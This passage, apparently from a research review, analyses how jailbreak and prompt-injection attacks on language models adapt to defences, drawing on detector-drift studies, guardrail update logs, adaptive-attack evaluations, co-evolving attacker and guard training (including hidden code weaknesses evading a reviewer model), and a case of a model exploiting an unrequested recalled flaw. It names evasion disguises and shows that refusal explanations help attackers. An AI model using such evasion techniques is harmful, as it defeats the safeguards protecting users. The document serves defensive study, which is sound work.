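The result shows drift that the detector did not cause. The detector ran on old data, so the people who wrote these prompts never faced it, and Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't know about it. The rise in the miss rate to 5.5% therefore applies to attackers who aren't trying to evade the detector. An adaptive attack could raise the rate much further and sooner. Some of the drift may still be a response to OpenAI's updates, because users voted for prompts that worked on ChatGPT, and a prompt should have lost support once an update blocked it.

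### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. The current detector labelled the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless queries, and they added those labels, mistakes included, to the next detector's training data. When they set each detector to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the period and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. Retraining on the correct labels did no better.

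Weekly self-training works if new jailbreaks are close enough to old ones. A detector that still recognises this week's slightly altered prompt can learn the alteration and be better prepared for next week's. But if it misses a jailbreak, it labels the prompt harmless and trains its successor to pass similar ones. The method did worse when it started with one week of human labels instead of a month, catching 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 98.0% for a detector that never retrained.

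The self-trained detector also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks written by two automated methods that were absent from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful replies. If attackers copied whatever got through, as in the replicator model, these prompts would multiply, and the detector would keep labelling most of them harmless. So the success of self-training in 2023 is evidence that jailbreaks were changing slowly, and that success might not last if attackers started to favour prompts the detector misses.

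For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that judges a prompt by its effect. When a reply is harmful, the system separates the request from the jailbreak around it and attaches the same jailbreak to ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. This detector caught 51% and 79% of the same two sets of prompts. The disguise still helped here, although Iliopoulos and colleagues expected disguises to be useless against a detector of behaviour. The system often failed to separate the request from the jailbreak when part of the prompt was gibberish.

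### The case against an arms race

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses records of 2.2 million actual conversations. Most came from two large collections of chats with the general public. Others came from users more likely to test a chatbot's limits, including participants in two events at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

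The researchers scored the messages for toxic language and used the scores to sort the conversations into three groups. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages were toxic (36,288 conversations), and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's were (73,941). The rest counted as normal. The researchers then compared the groups on a dozen measures of complexity, including message length, variety of vocabulary and how far a program could compress the text.

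Jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversation. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, the largest being that successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic.

Creo and colleagues argue from this that there is no escalating arms race, in which users would write increasingly elaborate prompts as defences improve. Users' prompts seem stuck at about the complexity of everyday conversation, perhaps because people can't easily devise anything more complicated, while developers can keep improving their defences. Creo and colleagues call this balance fragile because researchers might publish attacks that ordinary users would never have invented but could easily copy.

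The weak point in this argument is its method of identifying jailbreaks. A polite request for dangerous instructions counts as normal even if the chatbot answers it in full, while swearing at the chatbot and getting a calm reply counts as a failed jailbreak. If defences had led some users to phrase their requests neutrally, those users would have dropped out of the jailbreak groups, and the remaining attempts would have looked as simple as ever. The method therefore can't detect one of the most likely ways for attackers to adapt.

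The count probably also includes many conversations that involve no jailbreak. Piet and colleagues took their harmless queries from WildChat, one of the two large collections. To remove any jailbreaks, they ran the queries through a language model and read the roughly 1,200 that drew a toxic reply. Of these, 54 were jailbreaks, or under 5%. They used a different model and toxicity filter, and a narrower definition of a jailbreak, so the figure doesn't apply exactly here. But it suggests that most toxic exchanges don't involve a jailbreak.

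Complexity is also a poor measure of evasiveness. The typos that got prompts past the November 2023 safeguard made them barely longer or more sophisticated, and "V1agra" was no more elaborate than "Viagra". An attacker who can get through by rewording a sentence has no reason to write something elaborate, so attacks may be simple because simple attacks still work. An average over many thousands of conversations would also hardly change if 1% of users found a much better technique. Montanaro raised the same objection to the claim that spam evolves slowly.

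The chatbots' toxicity did fall, but only WildChat had dates covering a long enough period to show this, and most of the fall there came in a single step in June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute that step to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet Shen and colleagues found the June version of GPT-3.5 almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version. An update can evidently make a chatbot's replies less toxic without making it much harder to jailbreak.

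Ordinary users who sent openly toxic messages didn't become more sophisticated over the period, even though the models were changing. This fits the view that most attackers carry on as before, but it doesn't show what the more careful ones did.

### New threats to a guardrail in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, the Chinese security company whose guardrail is described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threat scenarios required an update to the guardrail. An automated system handled 14 of them. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice. The paper describes six rounds of updates in detail.

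In each round, Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and the system keeps mainly those that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The system retrains the guardrail and tests the result before deploying it. A round takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs a second stage of training, and about two of those hours are human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These times start when staff begin to confirm the threat, so they exclude the time the attack had been working before anyone noticed.

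A "threat" here is anything the guardrail handles badly, whether or not attackers have changed, so fifteen threats in two months, or about one every four days, doesn't show that attacks changed faster than Piet and colleagues found. Three of the six scenarios are new topics: false claims about national territory, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. The guardrail missed these because nobody had trained it on them. For example, a bank might find its chatbot answering questions about betting and ask Sangfor to block them, though people may have been asking such questions all along.

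The other three are disguises: requests in classical Chinese, requests framed as role-play, and requests rewritten in mathematical symbols. Even here, some of the guardrail's failures were false alarms rather than successful attacks. The original version caught 97.4% of the role-play attacks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. The updated version caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless role-play, so nearly all of the improvement was in false alarms. The gambling update, by contrast, raised the share of harmful requests caught from 42.6% to 98.9%.

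The paper reports that F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, rose from 73 to 97 for classical Chinese and from 58 to 97 for mathematical symbols. These gains are large, but they don't show how many attacks had been getting through.

### Attackers, testers and published papers

Anywhere from a few to all 15 of the threats could have begun with attackers, because the paper gives no count by source. According to the paper, Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers' feedback, their own red-team exercises (in which employees play the attacker), research preprints and security forums, yet every update responded to something that had got past the guardrail in live customer traffic. These claims can both be true if staff read about a technique and then look for it in the traffic.

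All three disguises closely match attacks that researchers had published, including one from a 2026 paper on classical Chinese. Attackers may have copied the papers, as Creo and colleagues feared. Or Sangfor may have found these disguises, rather than others, because its staff knew from the papers what to look for. Some of the live requests could also have come from customers testing the product.

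The paper doesn't show what attackers did after an update. The score on classical Chinese stayed at about 96 through the later rounds, but the test set was static, so the score only shows that the guardrail kept its performance on the old examples. The people who wrote in classical Chinese may have given up or switched to mathematical symbols, and Sangfor would have recorded a switch as a new threat.

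### Prompt injections on the public web

Public counts of real prompt injections are rare. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for them on ordinary web pages. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), a report in the Japanese technology press, describes the findings. Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month.

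Many of the injections Google found on websites were harmless or commercial. Some told AI assistants to talk like a small bird, recommend the site's own business, or go away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but remained crude. Many of them looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google found no significant number of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

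The rise in attempts without a rise in sophistication suggests that new people were trying prompt injection, not that defences were selecting for evasive techniques. Google's explanation is that, until recently, AI systems often failed to carry out the harmful task reliably even when an injection succeeded, so a better attack wasn't worth the effort. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work.

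The crudeness may partly reflect the search method. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, many of them articles about prompt injection. The search would have missed injections in unfamiliar forms. It also left out social media, and a web archive contains no private email or shared documents, where an attacker can target a particular victim. Two points in time are too few to establish a trend.

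Google's own products read email and documents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes prompt injection as a constantly changing threat that a company can't solve once and for all. Gavish is on Google's security team and may well have seen attacks that the public hasn't, but this description is an opinion and doesn't measure how those attacks have changed.

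### The logs that outsiders haven't seen

No outsider has seen the full logs of jailbreak attempts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. Piet and colleagues wrote that testing on the providers' own traffic would be the most accurate way to study how jailbreaks change, but that privacy restrictions rule it out. Companies publish some findings, such as Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the misuse of Gemini and other AI tools. But outsiders can't use such reports to count the attempts or check how the company classified them.

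OpenAI could have used its logs to follow every account that tried a well-known jailbreak in October 2023, before the November update, and see what it did through December. The shares of users who kept sending the same prompt, reworded it, switched to another technique or stopped would have given direct estimates of substitution and deterrence. Accounts that first appeared after the update would have shown how much of the change in attacks was due to new arrivals. Sangfor could do the same for each of its six updates.

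Someone would have to check a sample of the apparently harmless conversations by hand to find the attempts that the defence missed, because an automatic classifier would probably miss the same disguised attempts. Competition organisers can record every attempt much more easily, but their entrants signed up to attack and may behave differently from ordinary users.

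## Competitions and experiments in which attackers respond to the defence

The organisers of a competition know which defence each attacker faced. In Tensor Trust, one of four well-known contests in which people attacked language models, players wrote their own defences, so each attacker faced many different ones.

In the other three contests, the organisers chose the defences. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and its protection gets stronger at each level. HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition with cash prizes, also had levels of increasing difficulty. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, entrants faced several defences as they wrote emails to make a simulated email assistant do something its user hadn't requested.

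Where players have to pass one level to reach the next, as in Gandalf, the techniques seen at each level depend partly on which players passed the earlier levels, so comparing levels does not isolate what each defence selects for. Suppose 1,000 people start at level one, 800 with plain prompts and 200 with elaborate ones. Half of the first group pass, and 90% of the second. Level two then receives 400 people with plain prompts and 180 with elaborate ones, so the elaborate share has risen from 20% to 31% before level two's defence has blocked anything. Players also learn and may bring a technique that worked at one level to the next. Organisers could separate these effects by assigning players to defences at random and comparing their first attempts.

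### How volunteers differ from criminals

Contest entrants have reasons to keep attacking a defence that a criminal would leave alone. They must beat that particular defence to win a prize or a place on a leaderboard, and they lose only time if an attempt fails. A criminal can look for an easier target or give up. Contests can therefore show that a defence is beatable, but they can't measure how well it deters criminals.

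Entrants also have different goals from criminals. An attack in Tensor Trust succeeded if the model replied with two particular words, whereas a criminal needs an assistant to send money or hand over data. A technique that wins a contest may therefore be useless for committing a crime. Entrants usually learn at once whether an attempt has worked, while someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page may never find out whether an AI system read it.

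Records of real attacks suggest that most attackers try less hard than contest entrants. The prompt injections Google found on public web pages were mostly crude, and the makers of exploit kits left the same exploits in their kits for almost two years. Contest entrants are probably most like attackers who want something from one particular victim, such as the contents of a company's mailboxes, because these attackers can't switch to an easier target either.

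### Twelve defences and persistent attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defence. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks that weren't designed for their defence.

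The team used three kinds of automated attack and a contest with more than 500 participants. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes a prompt, scores the result and uses the score to choose what to try next. For each defence, the team picked the attack it thought most likely to succeed.

| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
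| Training the model on examples of attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers, 96% for MetaSecAlign, every case tested for StruQ |
| A separate model that screens for attacks | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% to 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded far less often than attacks adapted to the defence. Their success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested each one using its original procedure and the procedures differed.

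The rates can be high even if the defences block most attempts, because an attacker who revises a prompt many times needs only one version to work. If a defence blocked 99% of attempts, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker with 300 attempts would get through at least once about 95% of the time. Such a defence could still be useful against people who try once or twice.

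The attackers also had advantages that many criminals lack. The team assumed they had plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. In the tests of screening models, the automated attack received the model's confidence score after each attempt, which is much more informative than a refusal. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, compared with 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is helpful but far short of the protection MELON's developers had reported.

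On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest's participants together succeeded in all of them. One success by any of several hundred people was enough for a case to count, so the result doesn't give the chance that a typical participant would succeed. But if attackers copy one another, as Tensor Trust's players did, a single inventive person can be enough to make a technique common.

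The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Ranking the defences would also require the number of attempts against each one, since participants may have attacked Spotlighting more often.

### Defences that change nothing about the mix

In the study's most useful result on selection, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded against models with the prompt-based defences and those that succeeded against the same models without them.

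This result may be compatible with the 1% success rate of the fixed attacks, even though a defence that stops 99% of known attacks ought to exert strong selection pressure. The defence may stop the exact texts in a benchmark but leave the techniques behind them about as effective as before once someone rewords them. Attackers would then have to change their wording but would have no reason to change technique, so under the replicator rule each technique's share would stay the same.

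How far this holds depends on how finely researchers sort the attacks. A category as broad as role-play can change a lot internally while its share of attacks stays the same. The differences a defence makes may also be too small to measure in a determined attacker's successes but large enough to matter to casual users who try a prompt once.

Weak defences may therefore do little to make attacks more evasive, because attackers can carry on as they were. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) similarly found, in a laboratory test with adaptive malware, that blocklists that caught nothing produced no selection, while stronger detection did. *Whetstones* is a single-author technical report based on few runs, so it illustrates the idea more than it confirms it.

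Some partial defences stop certain attacks more often than others. The safeguard that Shen and colleagues detected in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 stopped widely shared jailbreaks more often than obscure ones. Nasr and colleagues think screening models still have practical value because they block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A screening model that stops those attacks but misses careful ones creates selection pressure towards careful attacks, even if a persistent attacker can always beat it.

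### A guard that stops direct requests but not persistence

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of uneven protection in *Self-Evolving Defense*. They tested guards on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, first with the requests in plain form and then with two automated attacks, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, that revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's replies. Llama Guard 3, a screening model from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored memory, both stay fixed during the attack.

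The team's own system, SED, updates itself without changing the weights of the model it protects. After each conversation, a language model judges whether the outcome was harmful. If it was, SED writes a general rule about what went wrong and adds it to a library. It gives the protected model the most relevant rules at the start of later conversations.

The table gives the attack success rates on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows X-Teaming's share of the successes if attackers used X-Teaming and direct requests equally often.

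| Defence | Direct requests | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 50.0% | 98.0% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 39.9% | 97.9% | 93% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 35.2% | 93.4% | 70% |
| SED | 0.9% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 89% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about nine-tenths of the direct requests that would have succeeded, but only a fifth of the X-Teaming attacks. Le and colleagues say the guard almost completely stops a fixed attack but fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts. That description fits the X-Teaming results, but the guard made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo.

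SafeHarbor let through more direct requests than Llama Guard 3 but was slightly better against both adaptive attacks. It reduced the success of direct requests and X-Teaming by more similar proportions than Llama Guard 3 did, so it barely changed the mix of successful attacks. On direct requests alone, Llama Guard 3 looks much better. If half of the attempts were direct requests and half used X-Teaming, the gap would be much smaller, with about 21% of attempts succeeding against Llama Guard 3 and 25% against SafeHarbor.

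SED and Llama Guard 3 have nearly the same mix in the last column, but SED let through about a fifth as many attacks in total. Like the pneumococcal vaccine, SED changed the mix a lot while preventing most of the harm.

SED's rates are averages over a whole series of conversations that began with an empty library, so they include attacks from before it had learned much. SED writes a rule only when the judge recognises a reply as harmful, so it learns nothing from an attack that misleads both the model and the judge. Piet and colleagues' self-trained jailbreak detector had a similar problem with unfamiliar attacks. SED's judge has the advantage of seeing the whole conversation and its outcome, but in these tests it used the same underlying model as the system under attack, so the two may share some weaknesses.

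Success rates also varied widely by model. Without any guard, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30% on GLM-5.2 and 19% on Kimi K3. For this attack, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with either of the other models would have reduced successes far more than adding either fixed guard to it.

### Attackers and a guardrail that take turns to update

The attackers SED faced revised their prompts but had not learned from earlier versions of SED. In *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), both the attacker and the defence learn over several rounds. The defence is a guardrail for an AI agent, a language model that acts for its user through software tools, for example by changing a scheduled bank payment. The guardrail checks every action the agent proposes. When it rejects one, it gives a reason that the attacker can also read.

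The attacker and the guardrail each keep a library of written lessons, which a language model revises after each round. The attacker records what worked, and the guardrail records the attacks it missed and the harmless actions it wrongly blocked. Training used 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same simulated setting. The attacker had five attempts at each harmful goal and could use what it learned from one attempt in the next.

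The two sides took turns until each had updated four times. The team then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the original guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Without a guardrail, it would have been about 97%.

The attackers kept improving slightly after the guardrail's average performance had stopped improving. The table compares each guardrail with the attacker it was built to resist and with that attacker's next version.

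| Guardrail | Existing attacker | Attacker after its next update |
|---|---|---|
| After one update | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After two updates | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After three updates | 37.5% | 39.1% |

One pair of tasks accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so the attacker's three gains are roughly one, three and one extra successes, and any one of them could be chance. The updated attacker in one row of the table is the existing attacker in the next, so comparing rows shows how the same attacker performed before and after a guardrail update. The guardrail's second update cut one attacker's success from 37.5% to 31.2%, but after the third update the next attacker was slightly more successful, at 37.5% instead of 35.9%.

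Which version of the attacker did best also depended on the version of the guardrail. The attacker's third version did best against the original guardrail and its first two updates. The attacker's second version did best against the guardrail's third update, so its success rate there must have been at least 39.1%, up from 31.2% against the previous guardrail. An update made in response to newer attacks seems to have reopened a weakness to an older one. Dalvi and colleagues saw something similar when their simulated spammer dropped a trick and later returned to it.

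Man and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a guardrail against a mixture of old and new attackers. On separate test scenarios, it let through 31.1% of attacks, compared with 36.2% for a guardrail trained only against the newest attacker and 35.8% for one trained against an attacker that never learned. Each version had only one training run, so differences of about five points are suggestive at best.

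### What a refusal tells the attacker

The same experiments measured how much feedback helps attackers. An untrained guardrail let through 30.3% of attacks when it gave one fixed refusal and 39.3% when it explained its refusals. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the guardrail's messages, the rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.7%. Most of the increase therefore came from attackers responding to the explanations. Jeremy Bowers had complained of the same problem in SpamAssassin.

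Refusing without an explanation also hinders harmless tasks. With the fixed refusal, the agent completed only 58.6% of them while under attack, partly because the refusal didn't identify which part of an action had caused the problem. After training, the guardrail explained its refusals, let through 31.1% of attacks and allowed the agent to complete 68.4% of the harmless tasks. A defender can apparently give honest users useful explanations without revealing much to attackers, but in these experiments the team's hand-written instructions weren't enough to do this.

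For its main test, the team stopped updating the guardrail and tried it on 677 new scenarios with three different agents. A different language model played the attacker and adapted its attacks to the guardrail's messages. With the best guardrail model, average attack success fell from 78.4% to 14.1%. No attacker had trained against this final version, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that one trained against it might find other failures. The 14.1% is therefore closer to the attack success rate against a newly deployed defence than to the long-run rate.

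A low attack success rate on a static test may not be due to the defence. With no guardrail, two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had attack success rates of only 0.1% and 0.2% on the fixed attacks in one benchmark, so any guardrail tested on them with those attacks would have looked nearly perfect. In the new scenarios, the rates were 66.3% and 73.9%. Adaptation doesn't account for the whole difference, because the attacker in those scenarios could also alter the user's messages.

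### Training whole populations of attackers and defenders

In both of these self-updating systems, the models' weights stayed fixed. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the models themselves, in two populations of four. The attackers rewrote harmful requests as jailbreaks, the guards decided which prompts to block, and a separate chatbot answered the rest. An attacker earned a reward only when its prompt drew a harmful answer, and the reward was larger the less confident the guards were that they should block the prompt. The two sides took turns training, and every 50 rounds the system replaced the weakest member of a population with a modified copy or a blend of stronger ones.

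After training, the team tested the attacker on 320 harmful requests that neither side had trained on. The table shows how often its prompts got past each guard and led to a harmful answer.

| Guard | Success rate of the trained attacker |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, an existing guard that took no part in the training | 27.8% |
| Co-trained guard, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Co-trained guard, halfway through training | 31.5% |
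| Guard trained against an attacker that never changed | 18.6% |
| Co-trained guard, at the end of training | 9.3% |

Before this training, the attacker had succeeded against WildGuard 12.4% of the time. It more than doubled that rate without practising on WildGuard, so some of what it learned to evade its own opponents also worked against WildGuard. A defence can make attacks on other defences more effective if the techniques attackers learn to beat it also work against the others.

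The co-trained guard had been trained against earlier versions of this attacker and WildGuard had not, so the difference between 27.8% and 9.3% doesn't show that co-training makes a guard three times as good in general. The guard trained against a fixed attacker is a better comparison, and its 18.6% suggests that training against an adaptive attacker helps considerably. Unlike the guardrail in FORK, the final co-trained guard showed no sign of reopening old weaknesses. It let through 5.1% of attacks from the attacker a quarter of the way through training and 6.4% from the halfway version.

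The two guards differed less on test prompts prepared in advance. On a public set of 1,725 items, about half of them harmless, attacks succeeded in 8.9% of cases with WildGuard and 4.6% with the co-trained guard.

### A flat success rate with both sides changing

Pahwa and colleagues ran the same kind of contest on computer code. An attacker edited a copy of a real application to complete an ordinary programming task while adding a hidden weakness. The system ran the edited program in an isolated environment to confirm that the weakness was real, and a reviewer model tried to spot it.

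The attacker's evasion rate against the original reviewer rose from 19% to 37% over training. Its evasion rate against whichever reviewer was current averaged 14%, with no significant trend over 1,000 rounds. The jailbreak runs had the same pattern. Success against the original guard rose from 14% to 41%, while success against the current guard averaged 11% and didn't rise significantly.

Both sides had changed a great deal, but a defender who recorded only the results against the current defence would see an almost flat line and might conclude that attackers had stopped adapting. The student project on SpamAssassin did not provide a way to distinguish these two explanations. Pahwa and colleagues could distinguish them because they had kept old versions of both sides and could play them against each other. A company could do something similar by running last year's filter on this year's attacks,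 as Calais Guerra and colleagues did with spam.

Apparent trends in such records may be due to chance. The researchers tested 100 code changes at each point in training. If the true evasion rate were 14%, sampling error could move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction. Three or four rising results in a row would therefore not show that attackers were getting better at evading the defence.

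The same problem affects claims about specialisation. Pahwa and colleagues decided not to measure specialisation by counting the pairs of versions in which each did better than the other against some opponents, because noise alone would make about 14 of 15 pairs look specialised. This is a reason for caution about FORK's finding that different attackers were strongest against different guardrails, which is based on only 65 pairs of tasks. FORK's evidence for a reopened weakness comes from about five tasks.

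### What happened to the variety of techniques

These training experiments could in principle show which techniques become more common as a defence improves. But their designers also controlled the variety of techniques, so the resulting mix partly reflects their choices. When Pahwa and colleagues chose which members of a population to replace, they favoured those that differed from their peers. In the code experiments, they also assigned the attacker a style of concealment in each round.

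The runs without such encouragement are more informative. In them, attackers narrowed their range, and learning on both sides tended to stall. The team sorted jailbreaks into six families, such as role-play and translation into less common languages. The populations used an average of 5.4 families, while a single attacker training against a single guard used 3.1. In the code experiments, when the team stopped rewarding variety and replacing weak members, the number of concealment styles in use fell from 5.4 to 3.2 out of six.

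This is roughly what the replicator rule predicts, but real attackers may or may not narrow their range as much. They are separate people with different skills, goals and information, and many never hear about the technique that works best. In the spam records, old and new kinds of spam circulated together for twelve years.

The attackers in the code experiments could change how they concealed a weakness, but every weakness came from a fixed list. Real attackers can look for kinds of weakness that the defender has never considered. The levelling off in these experiments may therefore partly reflect attackers running out of the options they were given.

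### Whether evasion makes an attack less useful

The disguise that makes a jailbreak evasive may also confuse the model, so the attacker gets a worse answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, across 28 jailbreaks, the weakest Claude model they tested lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the strongest lost 7.7%.

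If benchmark performance is a fair guide to an answer's value to the attacker, this difference could decide which technique spreads. In the earlier example, technique C got past the filter 90% of the time and technique B 60% of the time. With a weak model, a one-third loss in performance would reduce C's payoff to about 0.60, the same as B's, so attackers would have little reason to prefer the more evasive technique. With a strong model, a 7.7% loss would leave C's payoff at 0.83, and attackers would clearly prefer it. Defenders therefore can't rely on this loss in performance to slow the spread of evasive jailbreaks as models improve.

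Finding a technique that works can take many more queries than using it. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known automated attack sends the target model 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of text. An attacker with a private copy of the model pays only for computing time. An attacker who must send the queries to a commercial chatbot also risks being noticed and losing the account.

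As with an exploit kit, though, only the inventor has to run the search. If the result works for other people and 10,000 of them use it, the search averages about 26 queries per user.

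## How to measure a defence when attackers respond to it

A defence's block rate is an average over whatever techniques attackers happen to be using:

block rate = sum over techniques of (share of attempts × detection rate)

In the A, B and C example, the overall detection rate in the first round is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.05 × 10% = 82.5%. With the second round's shares and the same individual detection rates, it is 44.9%.

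A change between two dates can come from the detection rates, the shares or both. Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures, and their solution works here too:

detection part = sum of (average share × change in detection rate)

mix part = sum of (average detection rate × change in share)

Each average is over the two dates, and the two parts add up to the total change. No detection rate changed in the example, so the change in mix accounts for the whole fall of about 38 points. A static test set with the first round's mix would still give 82.5% in every later round.

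Now suppose the defender improves the filter between the two rounds, so that it blocks 50% of C instead of 10%. The table gives the block rates of the old and new filters on each round's attacks.

| Filter | Round-one attacks | Round-two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| Improved | 84.5% | 55.1% |

The defender sees the block rate fall from 82.5% to 55.1%, although the filter got better. Better detection added 6.1 points, while the change in the mix of attacks subtracted 33.5. The filter's improvement is worth two points on the static test set but about ten on the attacks now arriving. A static test set can therefore hide a fall in the block rate, and it can also undervalue a good update because it contains few of the attacks that the update targets.

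Calculating the split requires each technique's share of attempted attacks, which can't be found from a log of blocked attacks alone. The result also depends on how the defender sorts attacks. If attackers using A start adding typos that get past the filter, a defender who still counts these attacks as A will see a fall in detection, while one who counts them as a new technique will see a change in the mix. Neither part of the split identifies a cause, since the mix can change through drift as well as selection.

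### How a static test set can favour the newer defence

Developers often build test sets from attacks that worked before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a summary of the safety tests on its newest flagship model, describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models. Astra refused more of them than its two predecessors did. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to jailbreak them.

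This selection can produce a large gap between two equally good models. Suppose each fails on a random 5% of prompts, and the tester keeps only the prompts the older one failed on. The older model then scores 0% and the newer one about 95%. Attackers that played no part in Astra's training wrote half of OpenAI's prompts. That tests whether Astra had merely learned the habits of the attackers it trained against, but it doesn't remove the bias, because those prompts were also aimed at earlier models. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without looking at either model's results, or new attacks on both models.

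### What the other measures offer

| Measure | What it shows | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks later than the training data | How the defence ages | Dated attacks, and waiting for them | Responses to this defence, if the attackers faced another one |
| Adaptive attack success at a stated budget | How often persistence pays | Computing time and testers who know the defence | How many real attackers persist |
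| Time or money to first success | How hard it is to invent a working attack | Skilled testers | How cheaply others can copy it |
| Total harm, including displaced attacks | Whether people are safer | Records from other targets | Why the harm changed |
| Old and new defences against old and new attacks | Which side changed, and whether old weaknesses have reopened | Keeping old versions in working order | How attackers would have answered a different defence |
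| Randomised or staggered rollout | The effect on real attempts | Leaving some users with the old defence | Later adaptation, if few users have the new one |

The smallest change from a static test set is to test on later attacks, which is how Piet and colleagues found that their jailbreak detector became less effective over time. This test requires attacks that are newer than the defence's training data. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, includes a "temporal" condition but warns that it isn't a chronological split. The condition inserts public jailbreaks at a chosen point in a stream of harmless prompts, and nothing shows that the jailbreaks are newer than the classifiers' training data.

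Old attacks can inflate a score if they were in the model's training data. OpenAI found this when it tested Astra's ability to exploit known flaws in browser software. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A classifier trained on public collections of jailbreaks can also score too well on a public test set, because the set may contain attacks from its training data.

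### Adaptive success at a stated budget

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack matters. The study tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks put the request in a fixed disguise, such as a cipher or a role-play template. In another, an attacker model rewrote the request once to make it more persuasive. In the third, a tree search, the attacker wrote several versions, kept the promising ones and revised them after reading the replies. The study also ran a simpler iterative attack on only some of the requests.

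| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The tree search jailbroke Opus 4.8 about 50 times as often as fixed disguises did, and Fable 5 over 100 times as often. Both models look almost impossible to jailbreak when tested only with fixed disguises. The search had only three levels of revision, and a little over half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first level. A larger budget might therefore add little for this attacker, though a better search could gain more from it.

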